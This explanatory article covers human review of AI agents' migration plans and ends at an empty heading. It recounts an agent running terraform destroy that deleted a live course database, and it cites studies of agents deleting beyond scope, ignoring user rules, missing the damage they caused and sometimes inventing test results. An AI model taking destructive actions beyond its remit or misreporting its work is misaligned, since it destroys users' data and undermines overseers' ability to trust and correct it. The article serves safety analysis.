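# Human review of AI-generated migration plans before execution

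## What a migration is and where an agent's work can be checked

In computing, a migration moves data, software or infrastructure from one system or form to another while keeping it working. For example, a company moves its servers from a rented building to a cloud provider's data centres, or a bank rewrites a program from COBOL, a language from the 1950s, into Java. For decades engineers did this by hand with the help of scripts. In 2025 and 2026 they began handing much of it to agents, which are language models that work towards a goal by running commands or calling tools, with little step-by-step direction. The harness is the program around the model that runs its commands, shows approval prompts and enforces permissions.

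An agent usually starts by drafting a migration plan, an ordered list of steps, checks and undo steps. The plan is eventually run on the real target (the live machine, database or account that the migration will change, not a copy), where some mistakes are permanent.

Four safeguards can stop a bad plan or limit its damage. A plan preview shows what the migration will create, change and delete before anything runs. Launch approval is a separate step in which a person deliberately allows a reviewed plan to run on the real target. A trial in a virtual machine (VM), a computer simulated in software that engineers can copy and throw away, lets the plan fail without harming the real target. Backups keep a second copy of anything the migration might destroy. The preview and the approval help only if the person reading notices the agent's mistakes, and how often people do is an empirical question.

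### A small migration from start to finish

Suppose a theatre's booking site is on one ageing server, which holds the web application, a database of customers and bookings, a folder of uploaded posters and a job that emails reminders every night. The theatre wants to move all of it to a new server and gives an agent access to both machines.

The agent begins with an inventory of program versions, the size of the database, scheduled jobs, and the passwords and certificates that the application reads when it starts. None of the four safeguards acts directly on this stage, and anything the agent misses here will also be missing from every later stage. If it overlooks the reminder job, the plan will lack a step for it, and a careful reviewer will find nothing wrong with the steps that are there. Only someone who knows the site is likely to notice the missing step.

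Next, the agent writes a plan to install the same database software on the new server, copy the posters, export the database and load it, point the domain name at the new machine, and switch off the old one. The reviewer should see the preview at this stage. A good one would show that loading the database overwrites anything already in the new database, and that "switch off" in the last step means "delete".

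For the trial, the agent carries out the plan on a VM made from a copy of the old server, and somebody tries to book a seat. A missing library or the wrong database version shows up at once. Other faults stay hidden because the VM differs from the real system. For example, the payment company may accept connections only from the old server's address.

Launch approval comes after the trial and before the first command runs on the real target. The backup must also exist by then, typically as a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a disk, database or machine at one moment.

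Copying the data is hard because the theatre is still selling tickets. A copy made at 2:00 lacks a booking made at 2:05. Either the site stops accepting bookings for a while, or a tool keeps sending changes to the new system until the switch.

Cutover is the moment when users and traffic move from the old system to the new one. Until the new server takes its first booking, rollback (returning a system to an earlier state after a failed change) only requires pointing the domain name back to the old server. A day later, it means losing a day of bookings or merging them by hand. That is a good reason to ask for a second approval just before cutover, even if a person approved the whole plan that morning.

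Last, the theatre retires the old server. Deleting it leaves the backups as the only complete fallback, and the theatre can delay that by a month by paying another month's rent.

These precautions predate AI-generated plans. Special Publication 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must apply to their systems and many companies follow by choice. In the fifth revision, published in 2020, control CM-3 requires an organisation to review each proposed change to a controlled system and approve or reject it before anyone carries it out. CM-4 requires an analysis of the change's likely effects beforehand. An optional addition to CM-4 moves that analysis into a separate test environment, but NIST's baselines include it only where a failure would do severe harm. CP-9 covers backups. CM-3 and CM-4 emphasise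 security and privacy, so a change could satisfy both and still leave the theatre without its reminder emails. The controls were also written on the assumption that a human engineer had worked through the plan and could answer questions about it.

### Code, infrastructure and live data

How much a mistake costs depends mostly on what the agent is changing.

Code migrations are the easiest kind to undo. Programmers keep code in version control, a system that stores every earlier version, so if an agent makes mistakes moving a program from an old release of Java to a new one, an engineer can restore the earlier files. Anthropic's own large code migrations are of this kind. But version control restores only the code. If the faulty version has already written bad records to a live database, restoring the old program doesn't remove them.

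Infrastructure means servers, networks, disks and the rules that connect them. Many teams describe these in text files and use a tool such as Terraform to create them. The tool lists the resources it manages in a state file. Running the tool again recreates a deleted server but not its data, because the text files specify the disk's size but don't record what people stored on it. For example, an agent deleted the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a site that runs free data courses, including its live database.

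Live data has no earlier version unless somebody saved a copy. Suppose the theatre's agent merges two columns, "name on ticket" and "name of buyer", into one. The application may run without errors, and nobody may notice the loss until weeks later, when someone who was given a ticket as a gift is turned away at the door. By then, even a sound backup from before the merge is weeks out of date, and restoring it would erase every booking made since.

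Real projects mix all three, and so do the products. The plugin described on Anthropic's *AWS Transform* page lets the Claude assistant upgrade .NET code, translate COBOL to Java, move whole servers to Amazon's cloud and convert Microsoft SQL Server databases to Amazon's Aurora. Every job follows the same sequence of assessing, planning, transforming and validating, with a human checkpoint at each stage. The uniform sequence is easy to learn, but it does little to show the reviewer that a careless approval wastes an afternoon in a .NET upgrade and may lose a customer database in a move to Aurora.

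### What the products do in late 2026

For much of 2026, two large cloud companies divided migration work between agent and person differently. Microsoft's Azure Copilot migration agent gave advice. As of April 2026, Microsoft documented that it could summarise an inventory, compare strategies and their costs, interpret assessments of which servers were ready to move, and generate configurations for the "landing zone", the accounts, networks and policies that would receive them. People had to copy the servers, run the trial and carry out the cutover in the Azure Migrate portal. Microsoft's *Execute and track waves in Azure Migrate (preview)* describes how, as of late 2025, a person opens a "wave", a batch of workloads scheduled to move together, selects "Execute wave", then reviews and starts each flow. Because a person must start each flow, this arrangement has launch approval built in.

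In June 2026 Microsoft still listed among the agent's limitations that it "can't perform actual migration actions such as server replication". This limitation appeared at the bottom of a page that advertised "full end-to-end migration for VMware workloads" (VMware makes widely used software for running VMs). The agent also didn't support tasks involving Azure's backup service. It could do small tasks, such as attaching labels to servers, and Microsoft promised that Azure Copilot's agents in general would perform no action without approval.

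"Plans only" is an accurate description of the product as of June 2026, but it is doubtful after November. *Azure Catalyst at Ignite 2026* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of 17 November, places Azure Migrate within a broader product called Azure Catalyst and mentions "wave execution steps to automate replatforming migrations", in which an application moves to a different underlying service. On its product page in early December, Microsoft described the renamed agent as helping to "coordinate execution" while "keeping teams in control". Neither phrase makes clear whether the agent itself can start a replication or a cutover.

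AWS Transform, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), goes further, and its documentation is much more specific. *Migrate servers*, a chapter of its user guide as of November 2026, describes moving a wave of servers from inventory to cutover. The agent prepares a file listing each server with its recommended machine size, network and licence, and a person must accept the file or upload a corrected one. The agent can then install replication software on the old servers, which copies their disks block by block and keeps sending changes until cutover. Next it launches test instances, which are temporary cloud machines built from the copied disks. Unlike the theatre's trial, this test comes after the copying and uses the site's actual data, which makes it more realistic.

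In *Automate VMware-to-Amazon EC2 migration by using the AWS Transform agentic workflow*, Kumar, Alabi and Chowdhury of AWS specify who checks the work at each stage. A cloud architect and a network engineer review the proposed network and either approve it or ask for changes before AWS Transform builds it. Engineers test the trial machines, and the application's owner joins them for the cutover. The paper also recommends starting with a pilot wave of five to ten non-critical servers to test the migration process itself while the stakes are low.

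The product enforces some of these checks. When a deployment needs approval, according to AWS, the request goes to a separate tab and the deployment waits until a user with the administrator role approves it. Other checks depend on the customer's diligence. A team can accept the default settings and start at once, and it can test a few servers or all of them. Before the product lets a team mark an application as ready for cutover, it checks that replication is healthy. This confirms that the copy is complete and current, but not that the application works. A team can partly address this by attaching an automatic check to each new server and requiring it to pass before cutover, but this step is optional. AWS has also added actions that run on the old server at a chosen moment, such as freezing database writes before cutover, and asks teams to confirm each go/no-go decision as they proceed.

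AWS splits the cutover into launching the new machines, verifying them and "finalising". Finalising stops replication and removes the replication software from the old servers, and AWS warns that it "cannot be easily undone". Until then, a team unhappy with a new machine has a current copy of the old one to launch from. Afterwards, it would presumably have to start replicating again. Kumar and colleagues still advise finalising promptly once the new machines are verified, to free up capacity in the service. That suits a web server whose faults appear within minutes, but the theatre would do better to wait at least until the reminder job has run for a night, and an accounting system might need to get through a month-end.

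Large migrations strain the reviewer in a different way. AWS (2025) presented the agent as able to plan and migrate "hundreds of applications spanning thousands of servers", and added that it writes a detailed report to simplify internal approvals. The approver of a large migration may therefore be reading the agent's own account of its own plan. In a testimonial published by AWS, a manager at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco credits the product with planning the move of nearly 2,200 servers, with 20 million network connections among them, in days instead of months. A customer quotation on a sales page is weak evidence about quality, but it does indicate the scale of such a plan, and no reviewer would read 20 million connections. People asked for many confirmations may also develop approval fatigue, the tendency to grant requests without reading them.

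Customers no longer have to use AWS's own website for any of this. In May 2026, AWS opened its migration agents to coding assistants including Claude, Cursor and Codex (AWS, 2026), and in September it added instructions for planning and running whole migrations from such an assistant. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a language model to call outside tools. This setup puts a second agent and a second harness, with its own approval prompts, between the person and the servers.

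AWS also offers a division of labour close to Microsoft's older one for one part of the job, setting up the landing zone. Since October 2026 AWS has documented a mode in which the product analyses an organisation's accounts, recommends a landing zone and writes the infrastructure files for it, in Terraform's format among others, without deploying anything. The customer's engineers can then review those files as they already review code written by people.

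## How an agent's migration goes wrong

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live database behind DataTalks.Club's course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard scores. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and it runs commands on its user's computer. Alexey Grigorev, the site's founder, described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), a post in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He teaches Terraform, so inexperience doesn't explain the loss.

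### From a website move to a deleted database

Grigorev was moving the website of a separate project, AI Shipping Labs, from GitHub Pages, a host for static sites, to AWS. He did not intend to change the course platform. He planned to copy the existing site, move the domain's address records, put a rebuilt version on a subdomain, and switch the main domain to it only when everything worked. He still thinks that strategy was reasonable, and it seems to have been.

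The trouble began when Grigorev added the new site to the Terraform project that already described the course platform's network, database and servers. He wanted the site and the platform to share a private network. Claude advised him to keep them separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

At about 10 pm Claude ran `terraform plan`, which compares a project's text files with its state file and lists the changes needed. It then ran `terraform apply`, which makes those changes. But Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record that the course platform existed and began to create all of it again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, asked Claude why there were so many, and cancelled the run. By then Terraform had created some duplicates.

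Grigorev told Claude to use AWS's command-line tool to work out which resources were new, and to delete only those. Meanwhile, he packed the old computer's Terraform folder, including its state file, into an archive and copied it across. He thought the cleanup was over, so he pointed Claude to the archive to help it compare old resources with new ones. Claude unpacked the archive, and the older state file replaced the current one without Grigorev noticing.

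The cleanup was still going. Claude said it couldn't finish with the command-line tool and would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource in the state file. It argued that because Terraform had created the duplicates, removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed right to Grigorev, so he let Claude run the command. The state file now listed the real course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, network, load balancers and application servers.

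Grigorev found the site down at about 11 pm. He expected to restore the previous night's snapshot, but the snapshots had vanished from his account along with the database. He upgraded to a more expensive support plan, and AWS staff found a snapshot on their side that he couldn't see. They used it to restore the database about 24 hours after the deletion, including a table of students' answers with 1,943,200 rows. Without that copy, the records of older courses would have been permanently lost.

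### What Grigorev could see at each point

In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev added details that show what information he had at each decision. He had at least five chances to prevent the loss, some much better than others.

When he chose the shared project, he had the information he needed. He knew that it would save a few dollars and that Claude objected to it. If he had used separate projects, a destroy command for the new site would not have deleted the course platform. He had also kept the development and live versions of the platform in one state file, so a single command could reach both.

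The clearest warning that night was the length of the list from `terraform plan`. Grigorev expected five or six new resources, and Claude reported about a hundred. But he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts, and Claude started applying the changes while he was still taking in the number. A one-minute pause would have left no duplicates to clean up. Claude Code could have provided that pause. As Nolan (2026) pointed out in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, it lets users require permission before chosen actions.

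During the cleanup, he could have checked what Claude was about to delete. He told Rootly that he had declared production off limits and asked to see the list first. In his own post, Claude reports that it has identified the duplicates and is deleting them. Neither account describes him reading a list. Checking one would have taken some care, because the duplicates came from the same text files as the originals and presumably looked much like them.

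The moment when Claude unpacked the archive was the easiest to miss, because nothing on AWS changed and opening an archive is an ordinary step in comparing its contents with something else. The only sign of danger was the folder Claude unpacked it into. Grigorev regrets mentioning the archive before checking that the cleanup had finished.

At the last step, Grigorev saw a command and Claude's argument for it. The argument had been sound until shortly before, while the state file listed only what the cancelled run had created, because `terraform destroy` would have removed only the duplicates. Once the older file was in place, the same command would delete the whole course platform, and neither the command nor Claude's explanation indicated the difference. A list of the resources to be deleted would have shown it. Terraform normally prints this list and waits for the user to type "yes", but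 Grigorev's timeline records a command with automatic approval, which skips the confirmation.

His two accounts differ slightly on how far he approved this step. In the post, Claude announces the command and he doesn't stop it; in the interview, Claude suggests it and he agrees. In both, a knowledgeable person considered the step before it ran and found the reasoning convincing. He would probably also have approved it if a prompt had shown him only the command.

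Nolan traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The mistake left the agent without the state file, which by itself only produced surplus resources. The deletion became possible when the correct file was restored while the agent was halfway through a job based on the assumption that it was missing. Grigorev told Rootly that he would never have done this by hand, because he knows the result of unpacking a production state file into the working folder and then running destroy. He blames himself, not Claude. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he reads each plan and runs the commands himself.

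*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current agents would repeat reported mistakes. It rebuilt 96 publicly reported incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the suspected hazard, and ran agents on both versions. It classes the DataTalks.Club loss as a "wrong target" error. In its rebuild of a `terraform destroy` with an old state file, neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex did any damage in three attempts each, with approval prompts switched off. That is mildly encouraging, but an agent that fails half the time would still pass three tests in a row one time in eight. A second rebuild, in a simulated cloud, also failed to reproduce the deletion, and the researchers suspect that the public accounts leave out too much of the preceding session. An hour of interrupted commands, changing instructions and a half-finished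 cleanup may have caused the error, and that is hard to reconstruct from a blog post.

### The 290 reports of damaged files

Like Grigorev, the software company PocketOS lost a live database to an agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at SOSP, a leading operating systems conference, gives a wider view. "YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run without approval prompts. The study also introduces YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

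The researchers collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. GitHub, where users file bug reports against the products, supplied 205 of them, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's vulnerability database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers excluded duplicates and any case in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. To do this, they labelled the first 100 by hand to settle the definitions, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

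Zhong and colleagues found the model at fault in 168 of the reports. The model's errors fall into four classes, excluding 21 cases in which an attacker had planted instructions. A report can belong to more than one class.

| Class of error | Reports | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | An agent deleted a directory that the user had asked it to rename |
| Wrong scope | 50 | Told to delete the files it had created, an agent deleted all the project's code |
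| Incorrect tool use | 27 | Faulty quotation marks in a command wiped an entire drive |
| Unfollowed instructions | 56 | An agent discarded three days of saved work with a command that the user's rules forbade |

The problems often had causes besides the model. Harness failures contributed to 218 reports, and the way users reviewed actions or approved them with little scrutiny contributed to 105.

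These classes matter to anyone reviewing a migration plan because the errors don't all appear in the same place. A reviewer who knows what the task was may be able to spot a wrong goal or an excessive scope in a plan written in plain English. The reviewer won't see faulty quotation marks there, because the step "delete the old folder" is correct and the mistake exists only in the command the agent later writes to carry it out.

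An agent may also fail to follow an instruction that it understood when the user gave it. In 38 reports the agent ignored the instruction. In 28 the instruction had dropped out of the model's working text, as can happen when a harness shortens a long session to make room. Zhong and colleagues note that a better model alone can't fix this second problem. A large migration is a long session, so a limit that the reviewer and the agent agreed on early may be missing from the working text later.

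The DataTalks.Club deletion isn't in this collection, which mostly concerns files on users' own machines. Under these definitions, it would count as wrong scope, because the agent understood that it should remove duplicates but removed far more. If the interview's account is right, it would also count as an unfollowed instruction. The collection does include at least one migration that went badly wrong. A user who was moving a web application from one JavaScript framework to another with Cursor in YOLO mode reported that the agent deleted everything on the computer, including Cursor itself.

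### Damage that agents don't notice

Zhong and colleagues assessed harm in the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where a report recorded its reaction. It recognised the damage and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, such as by inventing test results. Claude's conduct in February fits the largest group, since it completed the destroy command and did not say the database was gone until Grigorev asked where it was.

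The rebuilt incidents, for which the researchers had full transcripts, show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues had a model examine 164 sessions in which an agent caused harm. In 64 of them, the agent had already read output that revealed the hazard, but it never named the hazard before acting. The researchers then added a note to each piece of tool output in scenarios where the models nearly always failed. With an irrelevant note, the five models tested still caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. A note of the same length that stated the danger and its consequence reduced harm for all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, while the other four improved less, with harm in as many as 62% of sessions. A reviewer can therefore infer very little from an agent's silence about a risk, even when the evidence is in the agent's own log.

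Among the publicly reported cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved permanent losses, which were total in 23% of cases and partial in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, such as a restore from backups, and 31% were easy to reverse, often with one version-control command. The figures include demonstrated attacks, such as leaks of passwords and keys, as well as honest mistakes.

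One of the permanent losses followed the pattern of a small migration. A user asked Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to reorganise some documents, and it copied them to a new location and deleted the originals. But the files on the disk were empty placeholders for documents that Apple's iCloud service stored elsewhere, so the agent had copied only placeholders, and 110 sensitive legal documents were lost. Careful people also move files by copying them, checking the copies and deleting the originals. Wang and colleagues found this failure much easier to reproduce than Grigorev's. Claude Code and Codex each repeated it in three out of three attempts, and lost no files in the control version. The placeholders in the rebuild could even pass the user's own check, which compared checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents). A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, no longer made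 the mistake when the researchers tested it in their own harness, so at least some of these errors disappear as models improve.

### Why public reports give no failure rate

The 290 reports can't show how often agents' server migrations go wrong, which a company would want to know before allowing one. The study has an unknown fraction of the failures and no count of the attempts. Agents could damage files in one session in a thousand or one in ten million and still produce the same 290 reports.

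For the same reason, the number of reports doesn't show which product is more dangerous. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and GitHub's Copilot in 28, but Claude Code may have more users who let it run commands, or users who are more inclined to file public complaints. Wang and colleagues say the same of their own catalogue, in which vendors' totals probably reflect the size and openness of their user bases.

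Even the percentages within the sample can mislead, because some incidents are less likely to be reported than others. Someone who reverses a bad deletion in ten seconds has little reason to write about it, so 40% is probably too high an estimate of how often damage is permanent. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that recorded when they noticed it, but harm that nobody has noticed is rarely reported. Migrations that silently drop one column in a thousand would therefore be badly under-represented.

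*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events and has the same problem. It compares the catalogue to NASA's collection of voluntary aviation reports, which is useful for learning how things go wrong but, as NASA itself says, can't show how often they do. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, against 8% for assistants that need approval. This gap reflects how the events came to light, and the registry can't be used to measure the effect of approval. Almost all the records about approval-gated assistants are researchers' demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, which seldom involve real victims. Only two describe attacks in the wild or accidents, against 33 for the autonomous systems.

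Even a large collection of issue reports doesn't show how often tasks fail. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) started from 16,586 GitHub issues about coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures, or 3.3% of the issues. They rated 326 of the failures high or critical and linked 170 of the 547 to data loss. The study also shows where the reported failures cluster. More than 65% arose during bug fixing or during setup and configuration, and setup and configuration are a large part of any migration.

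Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents and found that agents running on five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs. Every one of those runs contained a hazard that had already led an agent to cause harm. Without the hazard, the figure was at most 1%. These results can't be turned into a rate for real migrations because nobody has counted how many contain such a hazard.

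*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the rate of breakdowns between developers and agents across 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects. The overall rate was falling, but broken constraints and inaccurate progress reports made up a growing share of the breakdowns that remained. The study counted a breakdown when the developer objected to what the agent had done. By that measure, Grigorev's question about the hundred new resources might well count, but the `terraform destroy` that the agent ran a little later would not, because he said nothing as it ran.

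## Plan previews: what they show and what they leave out

Grigorev let the destroy command run after reading Claude's explanation, without checking Terraform's list of what the command would delete. Programmers call both the explanation and the list a "plan", and tools present both for approval, but they contain different information.

A prose plan is the agent's written statement of what it intends to do, such as "remove the duplicates, then move the domain". It explains purpose and order, so a reviewer can use it to catch a wrong goal. A computed difference is a list of predicted effects, which a program produces by comparing the intended system with the existing one. It doesn't explain the reasons for the changes, but it names any database that would be deleted.

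### Prose plans from coding agents

Several coding agents have a plan mode, in which the harness lets the agent explore but not change anything. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that in Claude Code's version, Claude reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, and the harness blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The block doesn't apply in sessions where the user has enabled skipping permission prompts.

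Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has a similar mode. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) gives "research how to migrate this database" as an example request. The agent can inspect the database's structure through read-only tools and ask the user about anything it can't find, such as a hidden configuration file. According to JetBrains' *Plan Mode*, the company's agent, Junie, produces a design document covering scope, key decisions and the reasoning behind them.

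A wrong assumption is very easy to correct at this stage. In Claude Code, the user can open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. But the harness enforces only the read-only restriction during planning. When the user approves the plan, the session switches to a mode in which Claude starts work. The first option on the menu is usually "auto mode", where a second model reviews actions instead of the user.

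From then on, the plan is guidance. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, describe such plans as "only advisory and without enforcement". They examined 21,120 runs in which a programming agent, using four models, tried to fix real bugs. The standard instructions were to explore the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and DeepSeek-V3 often left out phases or took them in the wrong order. Reminding the agent of the plan every five steps reduced the violations.

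Agents don't reliably follow plans they wrote themselves. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan and then carry it out, and checked whether the declared steps appeared in the declared order, allowing extra steps in between. Depending on the model, 12% to 25% of runs passed on a set of bug-fixing tasks, and 42% to 68% passed on one set of web-browsing tasks. On a second web benchmark, the rate fell from 62–73% for the shortest plans to 4–11% for plans of more than ten steps, and a server migration easily needs more than ten.

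These figures probably overstate the problem for the best current agents, because the models tested were fairly small and a run counted as a failure if a single step was unmatched. Departing from a plan can also be the right decision when a step proves impossible. Still, a reviewer who approves a prose plan is approving what the agent intends to do, before it has written the commands.

### How Terraform computes a plan

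The command `terraform plan` works out how the existing infrastructure differs from the configuration, without changing anything. *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*, published by Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, describes the command's three inputs. The configuration is a set of text files describing the resources that should exist. The state file links each description to a real object, for example the server called `web` to the machine with the AWS identifier `i-0a11`. The cloud provider's programming interface supplies each object's current settings.

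Terraform first updates its record of every object in the state file from the live system. Then it compares that record with the configuration and proposes an action for each mismatch:

- If a resource is in the configuration but not in the state file, Terraform proposes to create it.
- If it is in both but the settings differ, Terraform proposes to change it, or to delete and recreate it when the provider can't change that setting in place.
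- If it is in the state file but not in the configuration, Terraform proposes to delete it.

A `terraform destroy` run has the same effect as emptying the configuration and applying the result.

Terraform doesn't search the account for other objects that might match. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that early prototypes had no state file and tried to identify objects by tags (labels attached to resources), but not every resource or cloud provider supports tags. If a live database is missing from the state file, Terraform therefore plans as if the database doesn't exist, even if it appears on the AWS website.

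Generating a plan also tests the agent's code. *TerraProbe* (2026) examined repairs that language models made to faulty Terraform files. About 83% of the repairs removed the fault that a scanner had flagged, but Terraform could produce a plan from only about 40%. The study recommends comparing the plans from before and after a repair, because a repair can remove the flagged fault and still change something else.

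### The same three resources in three situations

Suppose the theatre describes its site in Terraform as three resources: a database called `bookings`, a disk called `posters` and a server called `web`. All three are live, the state file is correct, and someone asks the agent for a larger server. Shortened, the output looks like this, with `~` marking a change in place:

```
# aws_instance.web will be updated in-place
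~ instance_type = "t3.small" -> "t3.medium"

Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

The reviewer expected one change and sees one. The database and the disk don't appear, because nothing about them will change.

Now suppose the agent also tidied up the database's internal name while it was editing the files. In prose, that step would be "rename the database for consistency", which few people would question. The computed difference is more alarming:

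```
# aws_db_instance.bookings must be replaced
~ db_name = "tickets" -> "bookings" # forces replacement

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Terraform can't change this setting on an existing database, so it would delete the database and create an empty one with the new name. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* shows the same pattern with a harmless resource, where the plan records two actions, "delete" and "create". A reviewer who sees "1 to destroy" should stop, since nobody asked for a deletion.

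In the second situation, the system and the configuration are as they were at the start, but the state file is missing:

```
# aws_db_instance.bookings will be created
# aws_ebs_volume.posters will be created
# aws_instance.web will be created

Plan: 3 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

A plan to create all of a site that already exists must be based on a wrong record, even though "0 to destroy" looks reassuring. Grigorev had this warning when he saw a long list of resources being created. A correct first run of a new project produces the same output, so a reviewer can detect the error only by knowing that the site is live or by checking the account separately.

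Applying this plan would leave the theatre with a second server, a second disk and an empty second database. The fix is to find the state file or import the existing resources into a new one. HashiCorp describes a case where a failed run left a live resource out of the state file. After the user imported it, the next plan listed no changes, which is a good sign that the state file matches the system again.

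In the third situation, somebody runs `terraform destroy` with the production state file in place:

```
# aws_db_instance.bookings will be destroyed
# aws_ebs_volume.posters will be destroyed
# aws_instance.web will be destroyed
- id = "i-0a11" -> null

Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 3 to destroy.
```

HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure* shows that Terraform's confirmation prompt includes the sentence "There is no undo." This plan is correct if the theatre is closing its site for good.

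But suppose the agent is cleaning up the duplicates from the run with the missing state file. A state file that listed only the duplicates would produce the same three names and the same summary line, because the names come from the configuration, which is the same for the originals and the duplicates. The identifiers differ, perhaps `i-0b22` for the duplicate server and `i-0a11` for the live one. So the reviewer can't rely on the names and has to look up at least the database's identifier in the AWS console to see whether customers are using that database.

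### Dry runs and proposed patches

Many tools offer a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it. The file-copying program rsync can list the files it would transfer. In *Rebuild my homelab, make no mistakes*, a blogger describes how an agent spent about 17 hours copying more than ten years of files from an old home server to new storage. A dry run afterwards found nothing left to copy. The blogger concluded that the two copies matched byte for byte, which follows only if rsync compared the files' contents. By default, it compares their sizes and modification times.

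Azure has a comparable check, called "what-if", for changes to cloud resources. Microsoft's *Removing The Monkey Work of Migration* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent called Git-Ape turns a website's AWS configuration into an Azure one. The what-if check was available, but nobody ran it because the demonstration ended once the agent had generated the files.

NixOS, a version of Linux, suits previews unusually well because text files describe the whole system and earlier versions remain available. A forum thread called *Agentic control layer for NixOS that proposes patches instead of mutating directly* introduces Agentix, a tool that separates the work into three commands. The first has the agent write its proposal as a patch, a list of lines to add and remove in the configuration. The second builds and tests the result without switching the machine to it. The third applies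 the patch after a person has approved it. A later post in the thread describes a similar project, Aether, in which the model proposes a change, Nix checks that it is valid, and a person confirms it.

Other users of the forum were sceptical. One argued that with good version control it makes no difference whether an agent proposes a patch or edits the files directly, since unapproved edits stay separate from approved ones. Version control does keep them separate, but Agentix is useful because it builds the proposed configuration before approval, which gives the reviewer a test result as well as a patch. A second user doubted that a model could understand the many ways people organise their NixOS files. A build wouldn't settle that doubt, because a valid configuration can still be the wrong one.

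### What a preview can't show

Some values don't exist until the change happens. Terraform can't list a new server's address in advance because the cloud provider hasn't assigned one yet, so the plan shows "(known after apply)". Cloud Posse, which publishes guides to Terraform, explains that Terraform allows such gaps because computing every detail beforehand is impractical. The gaps can also make a plan inaccurate. In an example from HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan*, the plan listed two changes, one of them to a value that wasn't yet known. When Terraform fetched the value during the run, it was the same as before, so Terraform made only one change. This error was harmless, but people who often see changes that never happen may stop reading plans closely.

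Some failures also appear only at run time. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a Terraform file that refers to an outdated machine image. The file's syntax is correct and it passes automated style checks, but AWS can't build the server. A Terraform plan probably wouldn't catch this error either, because planning doesn't start a machine.

Plans leave out more when scripts are involved. Terraform can run a script when it creates or deletes a resource, using a feature called a provisioner. HashiCorp advises against provisioners where there is an alternative, and its page *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* explains that Terraform "cannot predictably model" what they do. OpenTofu's *Provisioners*, the equivalent page for an open-source offshoot of Terraform, explains that this is because a script can "in principle take any action".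 If the theatre's setup script empties the bookings table, the plan will list one new server but not the change to the table.

Terraform may also skip a script that should run. Suppose the theatre has attached to the database a script that exports the bookings before any deletion. The script runs with `terraform destroy`. But if the agent removes the database's whole entry from the configuration, the script is removed too, and the next run deletes the database without exporting the bookings. The plan shows one deletion in both cases.

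Git-Ape's migration had a script of this kind. The old AWS server downloaded and built the application every time it started, and the agent's first Azure design copied this. A second agent, assigned to criticise the design, pointed out that a failed build would take the site down. It also found that the planned file storage was unnecessary. A list of cloud resources might have revealed the storage problem, but the startup problem was in the script.

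A preview can also start from a wrong picture of the current system, as it does when the state file is missing. A milder version of this problem occurs when Terraform relies on its stored record without checking it against the live system. Large users often skip that check with the option `-refresh=false`, because each query to a cloud provider takes hundreds of milliseconds and providers limit how many they accept. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect. Another option, `-target`, restricts the plan to chosen resources and whatever they depend on, so a plan may be short only because Terraform examined a small part of the system. A reviewer therefore needs to see the command as well as its output.

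A prose plan may give the wrong picture simply because the agent lacks information. The home server's agent planned to copy files with rsync over an encrypted connection. It had no way of knowing that the new storage device had a modified rsync, which the owner had to enable in a control panel. A trial with a small batch of files exposed the problem before the long copy began.

Missing steps, such as the theatre's forgotten reminder job, are the hardest gaps to see. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), a study of errors in Terraform files written by language models, has an incompleteness category that includes leaving out entire resources the task implicitly requires. Terraform can report a missing mandatory setting, but not a missing resource that appears in neither the configuration nor the state file.

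### What a reviewable plan contains

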